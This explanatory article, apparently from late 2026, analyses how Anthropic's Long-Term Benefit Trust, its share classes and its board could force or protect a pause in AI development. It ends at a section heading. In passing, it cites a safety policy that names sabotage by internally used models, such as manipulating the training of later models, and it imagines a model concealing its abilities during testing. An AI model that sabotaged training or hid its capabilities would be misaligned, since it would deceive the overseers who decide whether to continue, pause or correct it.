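# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power to pause AI development

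## Anthropic, its Trust and what a pause would mean

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, founded it with five others. Alongside its board of directors, it has an unusual second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of up to five trustees who hold no equity in the company and elect most of the board. Anthropic itself warns that advanced AI could cause catastrophes. Because the trustees have no money at stake, the Trust is an obvious candidate to stop work on more powerful models if that work became too dangerous. Whether it could do so depends on company law and on exactly what one wants stopped.

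Anthropic created the Trust and its special class of shares in 2023, filed for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. The listing introduced a new set of share classes, so descriptions of the Trust from before October 2026 are partly out of date.

### How a Delaware company is run

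Like most large American companies, Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Stockholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and chooses its top executives. The executives run the business and hire everyone else.

Stockholders cannot order a Delaware company's chief executive to stop a project. The law textbook on Open Casebook says they have no right to manage the business, because Delaware gives that job to the board alone. They can vote for different directors, sell their shares or, in some circumstances, sue. A lone director cannot order a stop either, since under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* the board normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting. The board can set the company's long-term strategy and hire or fire its executives. Courts rarely interfere with the board's decisions. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's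 own guide, explains that judges will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

The Delaware Code allows a company's charter, the public document that fixes its share classes and their rights, to let one class of shares elect particular directors. By default, only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. The Trust relies on this provision. The charter may also transfer powers from the board to someone else. Anthropic could therefore have tried to use its charter to give the trustees a direct say over training or releases, but it chose to give them votes for directors.

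### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have wide discretion over how to make money, but they owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, gives that benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

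The statute does not specify how much weight each of the three should get. A director meets the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that shelved a profitable model for safety reasons would probably meet this low standard, and so would a board that read the same evidence and continued with the model. The legal form makes a pause easier to defend but does not require one.

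No Delaware court had ruled on these duties for thirteen years until July 29, 2026, when one decided a case about a private public benefit corporation that needed cash. Two existing investors had bought convertible debt that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the directors who negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the judge held this could not be the directors' sole aim in this case, applied the statute's lenient test and dismissed the claims. The ruling offers only indirect encouragement to a board that might one day put safety ahead of revenue, because it concerned a financing and the plaintiffs challenged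 how the directors had sought the best price, not their overall balancing of interests.

The public cannot enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders with large enough holdings may sue over the balance. Before the listing, they needed 2% of the shares. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, and at that price $2 million is about one part in 750,000 of the company. Many investors could therefore now sue the board for striking the balance wrongly, though the lenient test would still be an obstacle.

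A public benefit corporation's remaining obligation is to report its progress to stockholders at least every two years. Anthropic has said it will do so annually, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust.

### Why Anthropic added a trust

In its 2023 statement introducing the Trust, Anthropic argued that public benefit status was not enough. The status allows directors to weigh the public interest, but stockholders still hold the rights to elect, remove and sue them. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock, so they could have strong personal reasons not to weigh the public interest.

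The company's deeper argument was about externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who had no part in it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for better terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and saw that law and social norms had not yet adapted. It wanted some of its directors to be accountable to a body that would consider the general public's interests.

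Anthropic intended the Trust for "extreme events" and long-range questions. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly went together. As an example, the company said the Trust could make sure Anthropic's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. The board would still make the important decisions. Anthropic described the Trust as, in effect, a different kind of stockholder, and called the arrangement an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

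Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, similarly called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Theirs is an insider's account, but it is useful because it is open about the commercial side. The founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, and they wanted a structure that would bind the company to its mission while leaving room for investors' profits. For the same reason, the lawyers let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

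The Trust is legally a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries. Its trustees hold property to advance a stated aim, which here mirrors the company's own, so someone else has to police them. Under the Delaware statute that Counsel Stack reproduces, the trust document can appoint an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if it does not. According to Morley and his co-authors, the 2023 agreement let the company enforce the Trust, along with groups of stockholders who had held enough equity for long enough. This is slightly odd, because the Trust exists for the long-term benefit of humanity, but the right to hold its trustees to that purpose belonged to Anthropic and its investors.

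Anthropic never gave the Trust an express power to order a pause. Morley and colleagues listed its powers as electing directors, receiving advance notice of certain major actions, requesting information and consulting with the company. On the front pages of its 2026 filing, Anthropic described the Trust's authority as electing and removing the Trust's own directors, who fill four of the seven board seats. The Trust's share carries no vote on general stockholder matters, where the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the Trust gets advance notice so that it can act through its directors to block a step it dislikes.

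The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, gives the Trust a few further roles. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded in April that the Trust would receive regular briefings, could request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and would have to approve the choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must also both approve a risk assessment if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. This is the nearest thing to a veto that the trustees themselves hold, and it applies only when the company relies on marginal risk in its argument.

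Press coverage has sometimes gone further. According to the opening summary of *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, the Trust can stop company decisions. This fairly describes what a board majority could do if it agreed with the trustees, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the trustees themselves hold a general veto.

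### What counts as a pause

A pause is a company's deliberate halt to the training, internal use or release of more capable AI models when it could have continued. A company can stop one of these activities while continuing the others. Delaware law has no special rule for decisions to pause any of them. They are business decisions, so the board may make them itself, but in practice boards leave executives to make any decisions the board has not reserved.

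Halting a training run means stopping the long computation that produces a new model. The new capabilities are delayed or never developed, while customers keep using the older models. The chief executive and the technical leadership ordinarily make this decision. A board could vote on a single run but would have little reason to unless somebody had raised an alarm.

When a company withholds a release, it keeps the finished model but doesn't offer it to customers. The chief executive normally makes this decision too, though a launch that matters enough to the year's revenue may well go to the board. Investors would notice this kind of pause fastest.

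Stopping internal use is easier to overlook. AI companies use their own models for research and engineering, sometimes before releasing them to customers, so an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor. Anthropic's safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), identifies models used heavily inside AI developers as the most likely near-term source of sabotage by AI systems themselves, for example by manipulating how later models are trained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a separate review before internal deployment. Management normally makes the decision about internal use too, and outsiders might never learn what it decided.

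Slowing the general pace means spreading improvements over more time, through smaller budgets for computing power or longer gaps between models. It is not strictly a pause, since nothing has to stop. This is long-term strategy, so it belongs with the board more clearly than the other decisions do, although a chief executive would usually propose it. Dario Amodei distinguishes sharply between slowing and pausing. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

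Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed it to pause development whenever it sees fit. The policy no longer commits the company to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. The reasoning is that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise interprets the listing documents to mean that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. The argument may be right, and it means that trustees who wanted Anthropic to pause alone should expect a considered objection from the people running the company.

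### Forcing a pause and protecting one

Forcing a pause means making the company stop against the wishes of its management. Suppose, for example, that tests on a half-trained model suggest it is concealing some of its abilities. The chief executive thinks the problem is fixable and keeps the run going, and the board agrees. The trustees see the same results and want the run stopped. They have no authority to instruct the engineers, so they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected. The new majority would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. Training would continue in the meantime.

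Suppose the chief executive and the board decide on their own to hold back a finished model for a year. Revenue stalls, the share price halves, and a group of large investors campaigns for directors who will release it. The investors might well win at the next annual meeting of an ordinary listed company, but at Anthropic they cannot vote on most of the board seats, and the trustees could frustrate the campaign largely by keeping their directors in place. The trustees would then be protecting a pause, which means preventing others from reversing one the company has chosen. The pressure could also come from employees, or from founders who had changed their minds.

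Any rule that makes sitting directors hard to remove protects a board whether it has decided to pause or refuses to, so the same rule can help or hinder a pause.

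## The Class T share and the right to elect most of the board

The Trust's power over who sits on Anthropic's board comes from a single Class T share. Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on September 17, 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). This did not reduce that power, because Class T stock votes separately from all other stock, and whoever holds the whole class decides its elections regardless of the number of shares.

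### What the share does

The share lets the Trust elect and remove the Class T directors. When Morley and colleagues described the arrangement in 2023, Class T stock still carried a very small financial claim on the company. Under the 2026 filing it has no economic rights, so the Trust gains no money when Anthropic's share price rises and would lose none if a pause halved it.

The Class T share has no vote on the other three directors. Their election is a general stockholder matter, on which the co-founders' company, Founder LLC, casts 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The Trust has no votes on an ordinary stockholder proposal, such as one from a pension fund, and the founders' 50.1% normally has no effect when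 the Trust fills a Class T seat. Together, the Trust and Founder LLC can elect the whole board, and investors who buy Class A shares on the stock market cannot outvote either.

Anthropic wrote in its filing that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors. However, the election of a designated director, or that director's removal without cause, can be put to an employee vote.

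A contract may also limit the trustees' choice of directors. Shortly before the filing, loops noticed that Anthropic's charter referred to a Voting Agreement that the Trust appeared to have joined. Such an agreement could require the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. Anthropic had not published it at the time, so nobody could tell from the charter alone how free the trustees were to make that choice.

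The Class T share has no expiry date, whereas the founders' Class F share lapses if too few of them remain involved. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That slightly overstates the Trust's power, since other stockholders would presumably then elect the remaining three directors, but no single bloc would still hold most of the general votes.

### Why the founders cannot simply remove the Trust's directors

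The Trust's right to elect directors would mean very little if Anthropic's general stockholders could remove any director. Founder LLC, for example, could use its 50.1% to remove a safety researcher the day after the trustees elected one.

Under Delaware law, only the class that elects a director can remove that director without cause. At Anthropic the class has one holder, so the trustees need nobody else's agreement, apart from the employee vote on designated directors. Dario Amodei cannot dismiss a Class T director as he could an employee. The other directors cannot either, because a Delaware board has no general power to remove its own members.

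The same rule limits the trustees. They cannot remove Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board, since the general stockholders elect those seats.

"Without cause" means that the voters need no reason beyond wanting somebody else. The class rule does not cover removal for cause, which requires serious misconduct such as fraud or a betrayal of the company's interests. The general stockholders, led by the founders, might therefore be able to remove a Class T director who stole from the company. They would have a much weaker case against a director who had only voted to withhold a profitable model, because a disagreement about business policy does not ordinarily count as cause.

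### From one seat of five to four of seven

Under the arrangement Morley and colleagues drafted, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. The charter set the final increase for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

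Anthropic passed $6 billion long before the date, having reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. However, the eight months ran from the board's determination that it had passed that amount, which could have come later. If the board made that determination by the end of November 2024, the Trust could have elected a majority by the end of July 2025.

According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, to have the support of either 61% of the directors or the one director whom investors in preferred stock elected. The Trust's three directors would have been a majority of the five-member board, but only 60% of it, so they would have needed one more vote for these decisions. Anthropic had dropped this rule from its charter by October 2026, although loops thought that a private agreement with investors probably still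 gave their director some powers.

The board meanwhile grew to seven seats. The Trust would have lost its majority if it could still elect only three directors, so it now elects four. Before the listing, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to two of the other seats, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist, to the third. Under the new structure, the Trust still elects four directors, but the general stockholders elect the other three, and the founders have most of those votes. The early investors no longer have a seat of their own to fill.

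### When the Trust used its right

The Trust could elect one director from the start of the arrangement in 2023, but its first appointee joined only in 2024.

| Date | Change on the board | Trust-elected directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins | 3 |
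| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 |

The Trust's role has been publicly stated for three of the four directors and inferred for the fourth, Liddell. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, credited the trustees with appointing Kreps and Hastings. Anthropic said on April 14, 2026, that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) dates to February 13. But loops inferred that the Trust must have chosen Liddell, since the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi held the three seats that other stockholders fill.

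The Trust's directors first outnumbered the others on April 14, 2026, but lost their majority less than seven weeks later, when Kreps left in May.

Critics on LessWrong had complained for some time that the Trust was slow to fill its board seats. One reply was that the Trust had no deadline, that the critics were counting from the first day it could legally appoint someone, and that a few months was a reasonable time to search for the right person. All five seats were also full by the time of the reply.

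The reply is fair about the deadline, since the right to elect a director did not oblige the Trust to do so at once, and a hasty choice could have been worse than a late one. Its point about the full board is less reassuring, because the two Amodeis and Razavi held three of the five seats. As long as all three stayed, the Trust could not have more than two directors on a board of that size, even with the right to elect three. It got its majority only after the board had grown.

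Some critics worried more about whom the Trust was choosing than about the timing. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that the two AI safety experts among the original trustees had left, and found it potentially "quite concerning" if the Trust was also electing directors from outside the field. The later appointees, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, fit this pattern, since all three made their careers as senior executives of large companies. After reading the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz still thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

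It is hard to say how much the directors' backgrounds matter for a pause. A director without a technical background may struggle to challenge Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher, about whether a test result is alarming. But someone who has run a large company will know how to question a chief executive and is less likely to depend on Anthropic for a career. A board with both kinds of experience would be better placed than one with either alone.

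### Four votes against three

When all seven seats are filled and everyone votes, the four Class T directors can pass an ordinary motion against the other three. If one of the four abstains, steps aside because of a conflict of interest, or agrees with management, the remaining three cannot pass a motion on their own.

Kreps's resignation, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest, left the board with three of the Trust's directors and three others. The charter then in force gave the chief executive an additional vote to break a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei could therefore turn a three-to-three vote into four to three.

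The tie-break does not change the outcome of some motions. Suppose the three Class T directors want to halt a training run and the other three want it to continue. A tied motion fails, so the run goes on whether or not Amodei has an extra vote.

The tie-break makes a large difference when management needs the board's approval. Suppose that Amodei asks the board for money to train a much larger model, and the same three directors object. They could defeat the request by voting together if there were no tie-break, but the tie-break would let Amodei approve it over their objections. The three had already lost the power to pass a motion without help because of the vacancy, and the tie-break meant they could no longer block one either.

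This clause comes from Anthropic's pre-listing charter. In early October, loops still expected the company to amend the charter again before the offering closed. Anthropic's summary of the new structure, on the cover of the October filing, does not cover tied votes, so the clause may no longer apply. If Anthropic has dropped it, three Class T directors can again block a motion on a board of six, though they still cannot pass one.

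The Trust has the right to four seats, but they may not all be filled. On October 7, the Trust had still not replaced Kreps, and loops urged it to do so. In the filing later that month, Anthropic described the Class T directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count of seats that would be accurate even if one were empty. Whether the Trust's directors actually hold a majority depends on whether the trustees have since filled the vacancy.

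A full board matters more to the Trust than to the founders. When the two sides disagree, a full board gives the Trust's side a four-to-three majority. Losing a director from the founders' side only changes the margin to four to two, but losing one from the Trust's side leaves a three-to-three tie. Trustees worried about a coming decision could therefore improve their position considerably by filling an empty seat, without removing anybody.

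### What "controlled company" means

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules, meaning that one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. It appears to qualify because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, although those votes elect only three of its seven directors.

Most companies on the exchange must have a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must oversee executives' pay and the nomination of new directors. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements, but it still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts. Independence here mainly means independence from management, so an outside director who owns the company's stock may qualify, but an executive does not.

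This removes a backstop for the Trust. If the trustees elect four people from outside the company, Anthropic's board will probably have an independent majority anyway. But if they leave a seat empty or elect somebody close to management, Nasdaq will not require an independent majority. The board's independence from management therefore depends more on the trustees' choices than it would at most listed companies.

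### Electing directors and instructing them

A Class T director has the same legal duties as every other director. All seven directors must use their own judgment in serving the corporation and its stockholders, and have no duty to obey the people who elected them. They must also strike the balance that Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation.

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to withhold a new model and ask their four directors to vote accordingly. Three agree, but the fourth concludes from the same test results that the model is safe enough and that withholding it would mainly help less careful rivals. That director ought to vote against the trustees, and if the other three board members did too, the motion would fail by four votes to three. The trustees could try to persuade the fourth director or find a replacement, but they could not cast the vote themselves.

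In the filing, Anthropic denied that the Trust or its trustees have authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy, Popular AI reports. The trustees can advise, and they can choose directors whose views they know. A director who has argued publicly for caution in releasing models is more likely to vote for it than one who has not. This gives the trustees real influence, but they have to use most of it before anyone knows what hard decision the board will face.

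It is also uncertain whether a given decision would reach the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board can act without such a requirement by voting to reserve these decisions for itself.

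A board can also act through a safety and risk committee, which is made up of directors and has only the authority that the full board delegates to it. A committee asked to review risks can recommend that management hold a model back. It could order this only if the board had delegated power over releases to it, and the board could later withdraw that power. The Trust can influence a committee by electing suitable people to the board, but its trustees have no vote on the committee.

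OpenAI has given its oversight bodies more formal power than Anthropic has. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Anthropic's trustees can choose four of seven directors and have no comparable general power over releases. Stokel-Walker reports that both companies have created committees that are supposed to be able to intervene, but that it is less clear whether they work.

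However, the trustees are better insulated from financial incentives than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The foundation owns 26% of the business, and many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

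## The founders' and employees' checks on the Trust

The trustees hold no stock in Anthropic, but the co-founders and employees, who can resist the trustees' choice of directors, do. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. By November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed, its new structure had also given both groups voting shares with no economic value. The co-founders use their single Class F share to fill three of the seven board seats. Employees can use their Class E shares to settle a dispute over one of the Trust's four seats.

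### How the co-founders vote the Class F share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. The company wanted to insulate them from outside stockholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing stockholders to approve its plan to give the seven co-founders voting control. In its filing, Anthropic called the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

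Technology founders often keep control of a listed company by holding shares with extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. The founders' control usually shrinks as they sell or give away their shares. At Anthropic it does not, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% regardless of how much stock the founders own or how many new shares the company issues. Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

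Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Founders who had done so would have less to lose from a pause but would keep the same number of votes. A founder who started with $20 billion in equity would still have $4 billion.

Founder LLC, the company that holds the share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding but has no part in the vote. A majority of the members decides how to cast the whole 50.1%, so any four are enough, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Even if the other three voted their own Class A shares with every public investor, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

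If no majority of the co-founders can agree, Founder LLC must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders, which leaves the decision to those stockholders. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favor a candidate for the board, Founder LLC casts 60% of its votes for that candidate, and the overall result is also 60%.

The seven members cannot deadlock if they all vote yes or no, but they could if one abstained or left and the other six split evenly, or if they divided their support among three candidates. A bitter argument about whether to stop training a model might well divide them in one of these ways. Public investors would then decide the election, and they would probably care more about revenue than the founders do, though they would be choosing only among candidates for the three seats that the Trust does not fill.

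Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but both hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. Dario Amodei might have more votes than his own stock gives him. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the IPO filing's exhibits that let Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

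### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share lapses once the number of the seven founders in the LLC has been below three for 90 days. Until then, fewer people are needed to control the share as founders leave. Three are needed when the LLC has five members, and two when it has three.

Dina reports that the founders can also name a confidential, ranked list of successors. If those successors counted towards the minimum of three, the arrangement could outlast the founders. Lichtenberg describes the test as a count of the original seven founders, which would exclude successors.

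The founders may also give up control voluntarily, but not until ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting on the filing. If they don't, nobody can say when their control will end. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, suggests it "could be five years from now or thirty".

Anthropic's board will become staggered once the Class F share is gone, leaving the Class A stockholders to elect the other three directors. According to KSL, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so that only one group comes up for election each year. A board of seven would presumably split into groups of two, two and three.

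Companies once widely used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer or activist investor cannot replace most of the directors at one meeting. Delaware law also lets stockholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

As long as the Trust elects four of the seven directors, the staggered terms make little difference to who controls Anthropic, because investors could not win a majority even if all seven seats came up together. The terms mainly slow changes to the other three seats. They would matter much more if the Trust were gone. Investors who wanted to reverse a pause would then need to win at two annual meetings to replace most of the board, and the pause might have served its purpose by the second. The terms would also delay investors who wanted to replace a board that refused to pause.

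If the four Class T directors also serve three-year terms, the trustees will depend more on their power to remove directors, because without it they might have to wait up to three years to replace one. Under Delaware's default rule, they could then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. Anthropic's charter presumably does, since the company describes the Trust's right to remove directors as lasting.

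### Employees and the designated director

Class E shares belong to employees, excluding the co-founders. The shares pay nothing and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Rijo reports that employees lose them if they join a competitor, so rivals can't gain votes in Anthropic's elections by hiring its staff. Mann appears to qualify, since he is an employee but not a co-founder for the purposes of the filing.

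The most important of these limited matters is the designated director. There is only one, and this director holds one of the Trust's four seats. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, likewise found an additional approval requirement for one seat. 凤凰网 gives the steps:

1. The trustees choose a person for the designated seat, or decide to remove the director who holds it without alleging misconduct.
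2. The board's nominating committee can accept the decision or refuse to approve it.
3. If the committee refuses, the question goes to Anthropic's employees.
4. If the employees support the board's side, they override the Trust. If they support the trustees, the committee's refusal fails.

The procedure does not apply to the Trust's other three directors, or to a removal for cause. Employees have a say only if the trustees act and the committee objects. They cannot propose a candidate or demand a vote on a director they dislike.

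Neither Zinner nor 凤凰网 states what majority employees need or gives a timetable for the vote. Suppose there are 1,000 Class E shares, of which 600 are voted, 330 of them in support of the trustees. The trustees win if they need a majority of the votes cast, but lose if they need a majority of all Class E shares, because the 400 unvoted shares then count against them. The timetable matters because a vote that takes eight weeks would be too late to affect a training run that finishes in six.

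The Nominating and Governance Committee decides whether to involve employees. As a controlled company, Anthropic does not have to fill the committee with independent directors, and KSL reports that it is appointing Daniela Amodei. She also chairs the board, belongs to Founder LLC and is the chief executive's sister. If the trustees wanted a director who would challenge management, Amodei, a senior manager, would be one of the people judging their choice.

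Amodei needs other committee members to agree before he can refuse a candidate, unless the committee's rules let him do so alone. A Delaware board ordinarily appoints its own committees, so four Class T directors who agreed with the trustees could change the committee's membership to overcome a refusal, provided that neither the charter nor an agreement with the founders fixes who sits on it. They need all four votes, but would probably have only three when the designated seat is empty or its holder is the person the trustees want to remove.

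The committee may influence the choice without refusing anyone. Trustees who expect an objection might pick somebody Daniela Amodei would accept, particularly if they wanted to fill the seat quickly. In late October, one of the board's seven seats was still vacant. If that is the designated seat, the committee's views could matter as early as the next appointment.

### How the employee vote changes the count

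Apart from the designated director, the trustees can freely choose three directors and the founders can choose three. If each group of three votes together, the designated director casts the deciding vote. The effect of an employee vote on this balance depends on whether the trustees were trying to fill the designated seat or empty it.

| Employees' verdict | The trustees want to fill the empty seat | The trustees want to remove its holder |
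|---|---|---|
| For the trustees | Their candidate joins, giving their side a 4–3 majority | The director leaves, and the board is split 3–3 until someone fills the seat |
| Against the trustees | The seat stays empty at 3–3 until the trustees find an acceptable candidate | The director stays, and management keeps a 4–3 majority if this director supports it |
| Evenly split | The outcome depends on which side needs the majority | The outcome depends on which side needs the majority |

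If employees split evenly, the trustees would lose if their decision needed majority approval, but win if it took a majority to reject it. A supermajority requirement would give the side that wins ties a larger advantage. If two-thirds of voters had to approve, for example, just over a third could defeat the trustees.

Removing a director is the harder case for the Trust. Suppose three of its directors want to halt a training run, but the designated director sides with management, so the motion fails by four votes to three. The trustees try to remove the designated director, the committee refuses, and the trustees win the employee vote that follows. They now have three votes on a board of six, and a tied motion still fails. They must then choose a replacement, whom the committee can also refuse, perhaps leading to another employee vote. They would have four votes for the halt only after winning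 that vote too. The process might be faster if Anthropic allows a removal and a replacement to go to employees together, or if the committee gives up after losing once.

Replacing the other three directors would not help the trustees, because those directors already agree with them. The trustees would have to persuade either the designated director or one of the founders' three directors.

The procedure is much less of a threat when the designated director already supports the trustees. Neither the founders nor employees can remove this director without cause. The committee might be able to object at the next annual election, if renewing the director's term counts as an election. Even then, under Delaware's default rule, directors whose terms have ended stay in office until they are succeeded, and only the Trust can choose a successor. The director could therefore remain on the board even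 if the committee refused to approve another term.

### A safeguard, or a transfer of control

Trustees with no money at stake can still make bad judgments. Existing trustees choose new ones, so a small group with mistaken or even hostile aims could keep control of the Trust. With sole power to fill four board seats, it could take over the board without persuading anyone outside the group.

Fried, whose paper Fortune (2026) covered, argues that special guardians have harmed the missions they were supposed to protect. Fried thinks that at OpenAI "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety." On this view, Anthropic was sensible to make its trustees convince somebody else before they could be sure of a majority.

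Employees are a reasonable choice for this role. They know the company's models better than most outsiders, and many would notice if the trustees were acting on a false account of a test. The check is also narrow, because employees can reject one candidate or save one director but cannot put their own candidate on the board. If the trustees had good evidence that a model was dangerous, they would have a fair chance of persuading the people who built it.

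Mowshowitz, who sees a larger shift of power, expects the founders to keep running Anthropic as long as they have the Class F share, and concludes that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Vonk describes a company run by "seven founders and five trustees", which leaves out the employees, who could decide which group has the majority in a dispute between the two.

Anthropic's employees would not be neutral judges, because management hires them, promotes them and sets their pay, and their own stock could fall sharply if the company stopped releasing models. At OpenAI in 2023, staff sided with their chief executive against the board, and 凤凰网 suggests that Anthropic has made this kind of employee power part of its formal structure. Anthropic's staff might behave differently, especially if the dispute were about a specific danger they could see for themselves, but the trustees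 would be asking them to vote against their own managers and possibly to reduce the value of their own savings.

Mowshowitz's conclusion is right about the designated seat if the founders' allies control the committee. It goes too far if it means that founders and employees can take control of the board whenever they agree. They can limit the Trust to three directors by refusing every candidate for an empty seat, but the founders would also have only three. The founders get a majority of four only if the designated director is already on their side or one of the Trust's other directors joins them. Amending or abolishing the Trust is a separate route with its own voting rules.

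This is still a substantial change from Anthropic's original promise that the Trust would ultimately select and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can now be sure of getting their choice for only three of the seven seats.

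## How stockholders can amend or abolish the Trust

The trustees can fill board seats only while the Trust keeps its share. Anthropic designed the Trust from the start so that enough stockholders could change or end it against the trustees' wishes. The charter and a second document, the Trust Agreement, determine how many votes this takes and whose votes count.

### The charter and the Trust Agreement

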